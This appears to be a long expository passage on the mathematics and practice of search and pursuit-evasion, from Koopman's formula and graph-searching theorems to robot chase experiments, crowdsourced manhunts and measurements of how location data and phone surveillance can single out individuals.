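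Washburn also questions the assumption that each moment's search is independent of the last. Searchers and evaders move along continuous paths, so their positions depend on where they were just before. He tested the formula between 1978 and 1980 on student officers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, who played in pairs on a screen that showed each player only his own position and the growing disc. The evader had a ten-second start, the pursuer was four or eight times as fast, and a trial ended after a minute.

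In three of the four versions of the game, the results were close enough to the formula to pass a standard statistical test. In the fourth, which had a slow pursuer with a wide sweep, the pursuers did much worse than the formula predicted. The formula uses only the product of speed and sweep width, so it gave this pursuer the same 46 per cent chance of capture as one with twice the speed and half the sweep, whose results did fit. Washburn suspected that lack of skill hurt pursuers more than evaders in the game, and decided to keep using the formula until there was something better.

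Koopman worked out that searching in an outward spiral is generally best against a submarine that flees at top speed on a fixed but unknown course. Hohzaki and Washburn (2001) note in *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem* that the spiral fails if the submarine turns or slows down. One student kept sweeping outwards in spirals and found nobody, because his opponent had stumbled on the idea of going back to the centre and staying there.

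Hohzaki and Washburn also drop the assumption that the evader can run at top speed indefinitely. In their example, a typical submarine can travel at 15 knots, and a helicopter searches 200 square nautical miles an hour. If the helicopter arrives an hour after the attack, the basic formula gives a 25 per cent chance of finding the submarine, even if the helicopter has unlimited fuel. But the submarine's battery lasts only 2.3 hours at 15 knots, because the power it needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed. From their figures, it would last about three days at 5 knots. The crew must therefore choose between getting away quickly and staying submerged, and either choice helps the searchers. Hohzaki and Washburn could not solve this game exactly, so they give upper and lower bounds.

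### Perimeters and clues

A closed perimeter stops the disc from growing, so the chance of finding the walker can again approach certainty as the search continues. Two hours after the escape, he is within 10 kilometres of the prison, in an area of 314 square kilometres. If guards surround that area then, 50 searchers inside have a 90 per cent chance of finding him within 29 hours.

The ring itself is 63 kilometres around, so it needs 628 guards if each watches 100 metres. With the 50 searchers, that makes 678 people, slightly fewer than the 723 needed for a 90 per cent chance without a ring. If the guards need another hour to get into position, the ring must have a radius of 15 kilometres, which takes 942 guards. A perimeter needs few guards mainly where natural barriers already close most of it, as on an island or in a valley with two passes. At sea, Hohzaki and Washburn assume that no barrier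 will hold, because both sides are moving, neither navigates perfectly, and real sensors leave gaps.

A reliable sighting can reduce the number of searchers needed far more than a ring can. If someone sees the fugitive ten hours after his escape and the searchers get there ten minutes later, they have 2.2 square kilometres to search instead of 7,854. They then need 18 people for an even chance of finding him, just as if he had escaped ten minutes ago. The Coast Guard guide accordingly tells rescue coordinators to keep investigating until they have found the survivors. But if the witness saw the wrong man, the whole force goes to the wrong place.

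Vaguer clues make some places more likely than others. Planners can divide a map into cells, give each cell a probability, and search wherever an hour's work has the best chance of finding the evader. Every failed search lowers the probability of the cell searched and raises the others. How well this works depends on the initial probabilities. For an evader who stays put, *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* shows that merging several sets of beliefs into one map and following the best plan for that map can give a lower real chance of success than combining the plans made from each set. Its proof that the real chance still approaches one over time applies only to stationary evaders.

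If the evader moves, the probability that it is in any given place changes even while nobody is searching. Physicists use the Fokker–Planck equation to describe how a cloud of randomly drifting particles spreads, and it can also describe where a drifting evader may have gone. A recent research project on hybrid search, described in *Part 1*, adds a term that lowers the probability wherever the searchers look. The project simulates both evasive targets and targets that ignore their pursuers.

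### Certainty on a network

In the 1960s the caver Richard Breisch asked how many rescuers it would take to be certain of finding a lost person wandering through a dark cave. The mathematician Torrence Parsons turned this into a problem about networks in 1976. The searchers have a map but cannot see the evader. Their strategy must catch him even if he moves as fast as he likes and always guesses correctly where they will go next.

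Searchers keep track of which parts of the network are *clear*, meaning that the evader cannot be there. If an unguarded route leads from an uncleared part into a clear one, the clear part immediately stops being clear, because the evader could have entered it. Mathematicians call this *recontamination*. Where three corridors meet, a lone searcher who walks down one leaves the junction unguarded, and the evader can change corridors. If a second searcher stands at the junction, the first can check the three corridors in turn.

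In a version called node searching, searchers can move between junctions without using the passages. Each move places a searcher on a junction or removes one, and a passage becomes clear once there are searchers at both ends. The search number in this version depends on the network's *pathwidth*, a measure of how closely it resembles a long thin strip.

The definition of pathwidth uses ordered lists of groups of junctions. In each list, the two ends of every passage must appear together in at least one group, and each junction must appear in an unbroken run of groups. A list's width is the size of its largest group minus one, and the pathwidth is the smallest width of any such list. A single corridor with many junctions has pathwidth 1, because each group needs only two neighbouring junctions.

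Such a list is a search plan. The searchers occupy the first group of junctions, lift off from those that are not in the second group, land on the new ones, and continue this way through the list. When a searcher leaves a junction, every passage from it is clear, because each neighbouring junction has shared a group with it. The junctions common to both groups stay guarded and separate the clear part from the rest. The plan needs at most as many searchers as there are junctions in the largest group, which is the pathwidth plus one.

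The argument also works in reverse. For any successful search that never loses cleared ground, we can record which junctions the searchers occupy after each move. This record satisfies both rules, because the searchers must at some point occupy both ends of each passage at the same time, and they never need to return to a junction once they have left it. The number of searchers must therefore be at least the pathwidth plus one.

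Andrea LaPaugh proved that when searchers walk along the passages, giving up cleared ground and retaking it later never reduces the number of searchers needed. *Maximum vertex occupation time and inert fugitive* (2008) notes that others extended her result to node searching. Like the cop number, the pathwidth is hard to work out for large networks, and *A linear fixed parameter tractable algorithm for connected pathwidth* (2020) cites a proof that deciding whether the pathwidth is at most a given number is NP-complete.

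LaPaugh's result does not hold if the cleared area has to stay in one piece, for example so that the searchers can communicate safely. *From Pathwidth to Connected Pathwidth* (2010) points out that on some networks, a team following this rule needs fewer searchers if it lets the evader back into some cleared areas along the way.

### One hundred and one searchers on a grid

A grid of 100 by 100 junctions has pathwidth 100, so 101 searchers are needed to be certain of finding a hidden, arbitrarily fast evader. One hundred of them occupy a full column. The remaining searcher lands on the first junction of the next column, which frees the searcher beside him to land on the second, and the line moves across the grid one person at a time. Two pursuers can catch a visible evader on the same grid if the two sides take turns moving.

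In this comparison, the hidden evader is also faster. *Searching for an Intruder on Graphs and Their Subdivisions* (Bernshteyn and Lee, 2021) isolates the effect of hiding. Its intruder is invisible but moves at most one step per turn, and its searchers may inspect any junctions each turn, however far apart. The number needed is still 101, so on a grid the extra searchers are needed entirely because the evader is hidden.

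Their proof shows why 100 searchers fail. After each inspection, the intruder may step back into any cleared junction that borders uncleared ground, so the searchers lose the whole border of the cleared region. They can add at most 100 junctions per turn, so they make no progress when the border contains 100 or more. Bernshteyn and Lee show that a region of this grid with fewer than 100 border junctions has either at most 4,950 junctions in total or at least 5,149. The searchers cannot get from 4,950 to 5,149 in one turn, and at every size in between they lose at least as many junctions as they add.

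The shorter side of the grid determines how many searchers are needed. A grid of 100 by 1,000 also takes 101 searchers, though they need longer. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 takes 1,001. This is another reason to push an evader into narrow terrain before searching for him.

The number also falls if the evader cannot stand still. *How to Hunt an Invisible Rabbit on a Graph* (Abramovskaya, Fomin and colleagues, 2015) starts from a puzzle about a rabbit behind one of three bushes in a row. A hunter shoots at one bush per turn, and after every miss the rabbit must jump to a neighbouring bush. The hunter wins by shooting at the middle bush twice. If the first shot misses, the rabbit was at one end and can only jump to the middle.

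On the 100 by 100 grid, catching a rabbit that has to jump every turn takes 51 hunters. If the junctions are coloured like a chessboard, each jump takes the rabbit from one colour to the other, so the hunters need to consider only half the board at a time. They don't know which colour the rabbit started on, but they can run their whole plan once for each colour. If the rabbit may sit still, its colour no longer has to alternate, and the number of hunters needed goes back up to 101.

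### Slowing the evader down

The evader's speed makes no difference on a grid, but it does on other networks. On trees, which are networks without loops, no fixed number of searchers is always enough to catch an arbitrarily fast evader. Bernshteyn and Lee prove that three are enough to catch a slow evader on any tree if its passages are first lengthened in suitable proportions. While he is in a long passage, the searchers have time to work elsewhere. Letting some cleared junctions become contaminated again can also help against a slow evader. Bernshteyn and Lee give a small network where three searchers can succeed this way but would otherwise need a fourth.

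Schürenberg and Stahlberg (2026) extend this idea in *Blindfolded pursuit with delays of your choice*. They prove that a single pursuer can catch a hidden evader on any network if the pursuer can decide in advance how long each passage takes to cross. The pursuer inspects one junction at a time, anywhere on the network. Without the delays, the number of pursuers needed can grow in proportion to the number of junctions.

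One-way streets are the simplest case. The pursuer numbers the junctions from 1 to n, makes every street into junction j take j minutes, and inspects junction j at minute j. An evader who has to set off at the start will reach the end of his first street exactly when the pursuer looks there. Two-way streets are harder, because the delay is the same in both directions and the evader may come out at either end. For a network of m two-way streets, Schürenberg and Stahlberg's strategy takes time that grows no faster than m³, or n times m³ if the evader can wait at junctions.

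If the evader may have set off earlier, at a time the pursuer does not know, the proven upper limit on the pursuer's search time grows as 8ⁿ, so ten more junctions multiply it by about a billion. The proof does not rule out a faster strategy.

Planning a guaranteed search can take an enormous amount of computation even without delays. Researchers had already shown the hunters and rabbit game to be NP-hard, but in August 2026 Schürenberg and Stahlberg still described its exact difficulty as open. By October, *PSPACE-completeness of the Hunters and Rabbit game* (2026) gave an answer in its title. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and the game is as hard as any of them. One source of difficulty is that nobody knows a reasonable limit on how many rounds a winning plan might last.

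### Accepting a high probability

All of these guarantees assume an evader who always guesses right, which he cannot do if the searchers decide at random. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (2025) describes an early game of this kind, published by Joseph Bram in 1963, in which one player hides an object in a box and the other opens the boxes one by one. With 100 equally accessible boxes, a searcher who always opens them in the same order needs 100 steps, because the hider uses the last box. Shuffling the order each time reduces the average to 50.5 steps, wherever the object is.

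In 1965 Isaacs posed a version with a moving evader. A monster hunts a princess in a completely dark room and catches her when it comes within a set distance of her. *Problems of search and pursuit of unmanned aerial vehicles* (2023) credits Shmuel Gal with the solution for a rectangular room and Fitzgerald with its extension to any convex one. In Gal's solution, the princess runs to a random spot, waits for a while, and then runs to another. The monster searches randomly chosen narrow strips of the room, one after another.

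If the capture distance is small compared with the room, the monster needs an average time of about A/(Wv), where W is twice the capture distance. Koopman's formula gives the same average for a single searcher, so random search is close to the best possible against an intelligent evader in the dark. Washburn explains why in his discussion of the growing disc. If the evader's position were uniformly random at every moment and independent of its earlier positions, every search path would work equally well. A perfectly random search would likewise make every evasion path equally good. No real searcher or evader can move this way, but both can approximate it.

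Evaders have to randomise too. For a simplified submarine hunt in a row of ten cells, Hohzaki and Washburn listed all 25,312 paths that the submarine's battery allowed and calculated the best way to choose between them. The submarine should use about a fifth of the paths and take each of those less than 10 per cent of the time.

*Randomized Pursuit-Evasion in Graphs* (Adler, Räcke and colleagues, 2002) proves that one hunter with a random strategy can catch a rabbit it cannot see on any connected network. The hunter moves along at most one passage per round. On a network with n junctions, the expected capture time is at most a constant times n log D, where D is the number of steps between the two junctions that are farthest apart. This holds even if the rabbit can jump to any junction in every round, in which case guaranteeing capture would take a searcher at every junction. No strategy can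 reduce the expected time below a constant times n.

On the 100 by 100 grid, n log D is about 53,000 rounds with natural logarithms, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. One hunter can therefore replace 101 searchers if the pursuers can accept a long wait and a small chance of failure. A hunter who searches for twice the expected time has at least a 50% chance of catching the rabbit and can start again after a failure, so the rabbit has less than one chance in a thousand of evading ten such attempts.

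*Hunter, Cauchy Rabbit, and Optimal Kakeya Sets* (Babichenko, Peres and colleagues, 2012) gives a strategy for a hunter on a ring of n junctions. The hunter picks a random starting point and a random average speed between zero and one step per round, and keeps to that speed for n rounds. The hunter has a 1/n chance of landing on the rabbit's junction in each round, so the expected number of meetings in n rounds is one.

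However, meetings come in clusters because a hunter who meets a rabbit may well be moving in a similar way and soon meet it again. If they meet at all, the average number of meetings can be as high as a constant times log n. The chance of at least one meeting in n rounds is therefore only about 1/log n, so the hunter needs roughly log n attempts.

The random speed is essential. A hunter who walks at full speed and turns round at random moments needs a time that grows as n to the power 1.5, because the rabbit can exploit the constant pace by walking √n steps one way, jumping 2√n steps back, and repeating. On a ring of 10,000 junctions, that hunter would take about ten times as long as one with random speed, ignoring constant factors. The best rabbit mixes many short jumps with a few very long ones, and against it no hunter's time can grow more slowly than about n log n, the same rate that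 the random-speed hunter achieves.

These results assume that the evader cannot see the hunter either. *Randomized Pursuit-Evasion with Local Visibility* shows that two hunters are enough to catch the rabbit with high probability when it can see and react to a hunter on a neighbouring junction. Neither theorem covers an evader who can track every pursuer from a distance, for instance by listening to their radio.

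Randomness also helps only if there is a single evader. Bernshteyn and Lee point out that their hidden intruder is mathematically the same as an infection that starts at every junction and spreads from each infected junction to its neighbours on every turn. Guaranteeing success takes the same number of searchers in both problems, because they have to treat every place the intruder might be as if he were there. A lone searcher moving at random on the grid will probably find one intruder eventually, but even 100 searchers have no chance of clearing the infection, however they randomize their moves, because it really is in all those places at once.

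## Experiments and contests with robots, drones and volunteers

In theory, a faster evader on an open plain can dodge any finite number of slower pursuers forever. Robotics laboratories change two of the conditions behind that result by using walled arenas and counting a capture when a pursuer comes within a set distance of the evader. Under these conditions, two or three slow machines often catch a fast one.

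### Slow robots against a fast one

In *AMBUSH*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) sent three wheeled robots after a fourth that was 1.6 times as fast, in an arena 5 metres square with rectangular and L-shaped obstacles. Some pursuers hid behind the obstacles while others drove the evader towards them, and a planning program kept reassigning these roles. Twenty infrared cameras tracked all the robots to within millimetres, so the pursuers always knew where the evader was. The evader could see only 2.5 metres. It slipped out of the first formation within a second and broke through another after 10.85 seconds, but a pursuer that had moved to a better hiding place caught it after 14.7 seconds. At 0.1 metres a second, no pursuer can have travelled more than about 1.5 metres by then, so the starting positions probably mattered a good deal.

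The team then let people drive the evader. Drivers who saw only what the evader saw lost after an average of 12.85 seconds, sooner than the evader's own program did. When a driver could see the whole arena, the pursuers failed to catch the evader within 60 seconds.

In simulation, the same method caught 60 per cent of evaders whose human drivers had a local view. When the drivers had a full view, it caught 40 per cent of evaders 1.2 times as fast as the pursuers, 20 per cent at 1.6 times and none at twice their speed. The paper describes five trials per experiment, so the difference between 60 and 20 per cent may be only two chases, but it is in the same direction as the hardware result.

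Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*, flew two drones in pursuit of a third outdoors. Each pursuer carried a laser scanner and a computer and chose its own moves. The scanners only had to detect obstacles, because the pursuers got the evader's position from a system in which the drones share estimates of their positions. A hostile drone would have no reason to join that system.

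The wall of this arena was also artificial. The pursuers had trained in a simulated circle with a radius of 9 metres. To recreate it in an open field, the researchers added false points to the scanner data, so that the drones appeared to detect a barrier, though a real intruder would have flown through it. The wall matters because the simulated pursuers started 3.5 metres behind the evader and had to get within 1.4 metres to capture it. Casini and Garulli's condition for capture implies that on open ground, even an evader no faster than the pursuers could have kept away from them.

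Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026, *M²GRPO*) had two robotic sharks chase a third, which could swim 1.5 times as fast, in a 4-metre-square pool. The pursuers first swam straight at the evader and gained nothing for 9 seconds. They then nearly caught it in a corner, but it got away. After 26 seconds they changed tactics. One moved to cut the evader off while the other closed in, and they trapped it in the corner again.

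| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuers against one evader | 3 wheeled robots | 2 drones | 2 robotic sharks |
| Evader's speed compared with the pursuers' | 1.6 times | 1 to 2.5 times in simulation | 1.5 times |
| Physical arena | 5 × 5 m, with obstacles | Outdoor circle of 9 m radius with a virtual wall | 4 × 4 m pool |
| Capture distance | 0.4 m | 1.4 m in simulation | 0.3 m |
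| How pursuers sensed the evader | Cameras around the arena | Shared position estimates | Information received by radio |
| Capture rate in simulation | 100% in the main tests | 92–100% with two pursuers | 93% and 97% against two kinds of evader |
| Physical result | Caught in 14.7 s; not caught within 60 s when its human driver had a full view | Encirclement, no capture rate | One capture described, no capture rate |

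None of these papers gives a capture rate for its physical trials, so readers cannot calculate how much performance drops between simulation and hardware. In a related task, described in *UEREBot* (2026), a four-legged robot had to reach a goal while dodging fast-moving obstacles. It succeeded in 64 to 75 per cent of 200 real trials, depending on the measure, which was less often than in simulation. The paper attributes the drop partly to the robot's limited onboard computer and the more complicated ground. Losing sight of the target is another likely cause of failure, but trials that rely on cameras around the arena or a cooperative evader do not test for it.

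Even the simulation results are uncertain. Chen and colleagues' pursuers caught the computer-controlled evader every time in the main tests, but a method that works only 55 per cent of the time would still succeed in all of five trials about one time in twenty. The capture rate was 90 per cent on five maps that the planning software had not trained on. The paper also gives two averages for the time to capture in its hardest arena, 14.25 seconds in the text and 17.0 in the table.

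Li and colleagues ran 150 simulated trials for each combination of speed and obstacles in their main comparison, so chance is less of a concern. But the results can depend heavily on how the evader is programmed. A lone pursuer never caught a faster evader in an empty arena, yet with nine obstacles it caught an evader twice its speed in 72 per cent of trials. In theory, an evader only as fast as a lone pursuer can avoid capture for ever by circling a pillar. Simpler pursuit methods also did better among obstacles, which Li and colleagues attributed to the evader getting trapped. A better-programmed evader would probably have escaped more often.

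Adding pursuers shortened the chase but did not make capture more likely. In Li and colleagues' simulations, which had six obstacles and an evader 2.5 times as fast as its pursuers, pairs caught the evader in 92 per cent of trials and teams of four in 90 per cent. The average time fell from 12.5 to 10.3 seconds. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, going from two pursuers to five cut the time from 15.7 to 10.1 seconds, but the fifth pursuer accounted for only about a quarter of a second of that. They also found that a longer capture distance helped more than extra robots or speed. Mathematicians would expect this, since a longer capture distance closes the gaps that a fast evader needs.

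### Programs that learn to hide and chase

Pursuers can also learn by playing against an evader that is learning at the same time, a method called self-play. In 2019 OpenAI used it in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with movable boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps before the seekers could use them. Nobody had programmed these moves. Much of the later research has focused on getting such skills to work on real machines.

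In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained drones for one-on-one chases. The pursuer earned points for keeping the evader close and within a forward-facing cone of view, and the evader for staying out of that cone. The researchers added delays and random errors to the simulated motors so that the programs could handle real ones. In a laboratory with motion-capture cameras, a real evader dashed to one side, doubled back and got behind the pursuer before it could turn. *AgilePE* describes tactics like this one but doesn't report how often the real pursuer caught the evader.

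They also found that self-play can go wrong when each side trains only against the latest version of the other. The evader eventually stopped finding new defences, and the pursuer kept it in view more than 90 per cent of the time. A high score can therefore mean that the evader has become weak. Training against an archive of earlier opponents fixed the problem, but when the researchers concentrated the training on the most difficult opponents, the drones became slightly worse against simple, scripted ones. A pursuer's success rate applies only to the kinds of evader in the test, and a fugitive or an intruder might behave like none of them.

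Other projects differ in how much of the chase was physical. *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Unknown Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran its pursuit program on small Crazyflie quadrotors. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real drone chased a simulated evader, so the two could collide without damage. Drones carrying nets would be closer to what an airport needs, but *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested them only in simulation and warns that sensor noise and disturbances may change their behavior in real flight.

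### Ten red balloons

Contests with volunteers are not confined to an arena. In December 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, put up ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places across the continental United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won, and reported in *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) that it had found all ten in under nine hours.

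No team could have driven past every park in the country in that time, so the teams needed reports from people who were already walking past the balloons. The MIT team got them by offering a reward both to the finder and to whoever had recruited the finder.

*Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019) reproduces the team's own illustration of how it divided the money. Alice joins the team and invites Bob, Bob invites Carol, and Carol invites Dave, who is the first to report a balloon and receives $2,000. Each person further up the chain gets half as much as the one below, so Carol receives $1,000, Bob $500 and Alice $250. These payments total $3,750, and the team gave what was left of the $4,000 set aside for each balloon to charity. However long the chain grows, the halving payments never add up to more than $4,000, so the total paid for ten balloons could not exceed the prize.

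If only the finder were paid, everyone Alice told about the contest would be a potential rival. A bonus for directly recruiting the finder would give her a reason to tell people who might see a balloon. Under the MIT scheme, she could also gain by telling someone who knew a lot of people, such as a student in Boston who couldn't see a balloon in Texas but might have a friend with a cousin there.

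Dave could cheat this scheme by signing up again under a false name, as his own recruit, before reporting the balloon. He would then collect $2,000 as the finder and $1,000 as the recruiter, while Carol would get $500 instead of $1,000. Few people may think of this in a contest that lasts a day, but a permanent reward scheme would have to check identities.

False sightings were a more immediate problem, because anyone could send one in and rival teams had a reason to. The MIT team gave more weight to a place that several people had reported. It also checked whether the sender's internet address was near the reported balloon, and whether the photograph showed the DARPA official and banner that accompanied the real ones. Agreement between strangers is strong evidence because false reports rarely match by chance. If two pranksters each pick one of a thousand parks at random, they will name the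 same park only once in a thousand times. The check fails when pranksters coordinate or copy a rumour, and then the team has to rely on the other two checks.

The balloons were much easier to find than a fugitive. They were bright, stationary and in public view, and every team knew how many there were. The contest ran only once, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the payments and how much from MIT's reputation or luck. The winner's time was the best of a large field, and a typical team did far worse. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (2020), a review written ten years after the balloon hunt, cites a news report that nobody won CLIQR, a similar DARPA contest held later to find printed codes.

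### Five people in five cities

In the 2012 Tag Challenge, teams had 12 hours to locate and photograph five volunteers in five cities in the United States and Europe, given only one mug shot of each. The winning team found three of them.

*Targeted Social Mobilisation in a Global Manhunt* (2013), the winners' own account, examines how the request for help spread. People could forward it to everyone they knew or choose friends who were likely to be useful, for instance because they lived in one of the five cities. The team could not ask every sender about their intentions, so it used a mathematical model to estimate that about one message in three was targeted at such friends during the most urgent period.

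Targeted messages save effort because most internet users are nowhere near Stockholm or Bratislava, two of the cities in the contest. They cannot help if people in the right city fail to notice a volunteer. Unlike the balloons, the volunteers could move about, and passers-by had to recognise a stranger's face from one photograph.

The account describes its finding as "12 hours of separation" between individuals, although two of the five targets were still at large when the 12 hours ended. Five people are too few to estimate a general success rate, since finding three of them is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The volunteers had also agreed to appear in public in a known city on a known day, and the organisers had supplied their photographs. Police often lack at least one of these advantages, and a fugitive who sees his picture in the news can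 stay indoors until interest fades. The deadline gave searchers less time but also kept their attention on a task they would probably have abandoned after a week.

### A writer on the run

The journalist Evan Ratliff lasted much longer, 25 days, according to MPR News' *Hiding your online tracks* (2010). He set out on 15 August 2009 to disappear within the United States for 30 days, in a contest run by *Wired* magazine. Anyone who found him in time would win $5,000, and he would get $3,000 if nobody did, according to ABC News' *'Missing' Wired Magazine Writer Tracked Down* (2009). Hundreds and perhaps thousands of people joined the search.

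He had prepared for months. The Knight Foundation's *How he got found* quotes him on growing out his hair and beard and withdrawing extra cash, which he stored in a hollowed-out book. He also planned to track his pursuers online, and doing so helped them catch him.

Jeff Reifman, a searcher in Seattle, had a Facebook application for people following the hunt. KPBS (2009) reports that he saw a picture of Ratliff disguised with shaggy hair, a goatee and glasses, and recognised him as one of the application's users, who called himself James Donald Gatz. That led to a Twitter account that followed Naked Pizza, a New Orleans business that sold gluten-free pizza. Ratliff cannot eat gluten because he has coeliac disease. Jenn Eaker, writing for CBS News, adds that Reifman also located Ratliff through his internet address.

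Reifman emailed the owner of the pizza business, who at first thought the message was a scam. Once convinced, the owner gave his staff photographs of Ratliff and flagged every gluten-free order. Because Ratliff needed gluten-free food, which few places sold, the searchers could watch for one kind of order at one business instead of searching the whole country. The staff still didn't find him until *Wired* leaked another clue. They caught him on the street on 8 September, when he was on his way to pick up pizza.

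The searchers had some of the information that police would seek. Vice recounts that *Wired* passed on Ratliff's credit card activity and logs of his calls and emails. Police normally need legal authority for such records, but with it they can choose which ones to demand and get them quickly, while the searchers had only what the magazine published. The searchers also could not compel Facebook to release login records, ask a phone company to locate his handset, collect security camera footage, search a flat, question his friends under oath or arrest him. To win, a searcher had to take his photograph and say a password to him.

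The organisers also had a reason to supply leads, because a hunt without any would have made a dull magazine story. In one of the first-hand accounts collected in *Vanish* (Thompson, Selinker and colleagues, 2009), Mike Selinker describes posing as a friend of Ratliff's and giving a searcher the first four characters of a car number plate. Anyone who looked up the plate would find a confirming message that Selinker had written. The 25 days therefore measure how long one well-prepared man lasted against a crowd that was receiving help.

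Ratliff told Eaker that *Wired* had offered him more money if he did one thing every day, and that this "helped expose me a little more". A fugitive facing prison has strong reason to avoid such risks, and no date after which he can safely come home.

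## Measurements of surveillance: how much coverage finds one person

Stored records that Ratliff's pursuers could not demand can help police identify a suspect. For example, they can show which phone was near a bank during a robbery and which house it was in every night. They may not show where the robber is now, because he may have since discarded the phone.

### Four points in a phone record

Phone companies record the time of each call and the antenna that handled it. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues, analysed such records for 1.5 million people over 15 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Identifying individuals through mobile tracking*. It measured *unicity*, the share of people who are the only match in the data for a few points picked at random from their own records. Each point is a place and a time. Four points were enough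 to single out 95 per cent of people, according to *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021).

A few points are enough to single out one person because each point removes most of the remaining candidates. If only one person in 1,000 was near a given antenna in a given hour, the first point leaves about 1,000 candidates in a database of a million people, the second leaves about one besides the target, and the third almost certainly leaves nobody else. Real movements overlap more than this, since neighbours use the same antennas and commute at the same times. Farzanehfar and colleagues studied three months of records on a million people, with times to the nearest hour and places to about a square kilometre. They found that two points singled out 69 per cent of people, three 93 per cent and four 98 per cent.

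The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam objected that the databases in these studies were too small. He estimated that four points would single out only about 1 per cent of people in a database of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested his method on their own data, which covered a million people. Applied to a sample of 200,000, the method gave an estimate that two points would single out 30 per cent of the million, but the true figure was about 70 per cent. The method gives the lowest estimate the sample allows because it assumes that everyone who is not unique has exactly one match.

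Using a statistical model, they estimate that four points would single out 93 per cent of people in a country of 60 million. The lower limit they could prove is 22 per cent with four points and 87 per cent with five. When they varied the model's assumptions for a population of 20 million, the share ranged from 43 per cent to nearly everyone. El Emam's 1 per cent looks wrong, but nobody has measured the true figure at that scale.

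Results also vary between places. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of people in Shenzhen, and that further points raised this only to about 80 per cent. The paper notes that many people there make few calls or have more than one number, and a fugitive would have good reason to do both.

All these figures measure how well a person can be identified in stored records. Pursuers must already know four places where the target was, and a match gives them an account number and the past movements recorded under it. This can still help them find him, because the ten places a person visits most account for more than 85 per cent of the activity in an average trace. Police can watch those places, though this becomes less useful if he changes his habits.

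### Phones that detect other phones

A smartphone can pick up Wi-Fi or Bluetooth signals from phones around it. An attacker who controls some people's phones, for instance through a dishonest app, can therefore locate nearby people who never installed it. Radaelli, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Surveillance in the Networked Age*, estimated that controlling 1 per cent of London's phones would expose the locations of 56 per cent of Londoners, and that controlling 10 per cent would expose 84 per cent.

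Nobody ran this experiment in London. The data came from about 600 students in Copenhagen, whose phones had looked for one another by Bluetooth every five minutes for a month. The researchers took one square kilometre and one hour at a time, treated a random selection of phones as compromised, and counted how many of the other students at least one of these phones had detected. The share was roughly

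0.13 ln(n) − 0.05,

where n is the number of compromised phones in the square kilometre. They then applied the formula to census figures for London and three other cities.

Under this formula, each doubling of the number of compromised phones adds about nine percentage points to the share of people exposed. In a square kilometre with 10,000 residents, 100 compromised phones expose 55 per cent of people and 1,000 expose 85 per cent. The first 100 phones expose more people than the next 900 add, because the later phones mostly detect people whom other phones have already detected.

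The estimate for 10 per cent of phones is the weaker of the two because it relies on densities of compromised phones greater than the number of students in the whole study. Students at one university probably also spend more time near each other than strangers do. Radaelli and colleagues acknowledge that lifestyle differences could bias the result, but argue that the chance of detection depends mainly on how many compromised phones are nearby. They add that Wi-Fi reaches further than Bluetooth, which would make their figures too low.

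Of the three main studies, this one comes closest to measuring whether someone can be found now, because it counts people detected within a single hour. It assumes that the target carries a switched-on phone that the attacker can recognise. Some phones try to prevent recognition by changing the identifier they broadcast.

Radaelli and colleagues also studied who contacts whom, using four weeks of calls and texts between 1.4 million customers of one phone company. An observer with the records of 1 per cent of customers sees about 2 per cent of all communications, because each call or text involves two customers. US rules also let intelligence agencies collect the records of a suspect's contacts. Under that rule, the same 1 per cent exposed 46 per cent of communications over a month. An earlier rule, which also covered the contacts' contacts, would have exposed 98 per cent.

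A phone network is easier to observe when some people in it have very many contacts, and harder when friends form closed circles, because following their calls keeps leading back to the same few people. Records of who called whom don't give a fugitive's location, but they may show which friend would take him in.

### Taxis as moving sensors

*Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets* (O'Keeffe, Anjomshoaa and colleagues, 2018) estimates how many taxis with sensors are needed to cover a city's streets. The proposed uses were monitoring air quality and finding potholes, but roof cameras would cover the same streets. The study used taxi trip records from nine cities to count the street segments that a random selection of taxis passed at least once in a day. In Manhattan, ten taxis covered a third of the segments, and 30 covered more than half.

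In the Chinese cities where the researchers could follow individual vehicles, about 5 per cent of the taxi fleet, or some 200 taxis, covered half the street segments, but covering 80 per cent took about 65 per cent of the fleet.

They explain the slowdown by treating each segment as a bin and each passing taxi as a ball that lands in one. Let N be the number of segments, n the number of taxis and B the number of segments an average taxi passes in a day. If a fraction pᵢ of all passes fall on segment i, the expected share of segments covered is about

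1 − (1/N) Σ (1 − pᵢ)^(Bn).

If every segment were equally popular, this would reduce to Koopman's random search formula, 1 − exp(−Bn/N). Each extra taxi would still add less coverage than the last, as in any random search, but raising coverage from 50 to 80 per cent would take only 2.3 times as many taxis. In the data it took 13 times as many, because taxis crowd into popular streets. At Beijing's average of 245 segments per taxi, 200 taxis make 49,000 passes a day. At least one taxi is almost certain to use a street that gets one pass in 10,000, but the chance is 5 per cent for a street that gets one in a million. With 2,000 taxis, that chance would rise to only 39 per cent.

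The percentages leave out streets that no taxi in the data ever used. These were about 9 per cent of streets in Manhattan but about half in Beijing, so covering half of the "scannable" segments in Beijing means covering about a quarter of all segments. The count also omits driving without passengers, which would improve coverage somewhat. The unused streets are still a serious gap in a search for a fugitive, who can choose which street to be on, so an average over streets overstates the chance of finding one.

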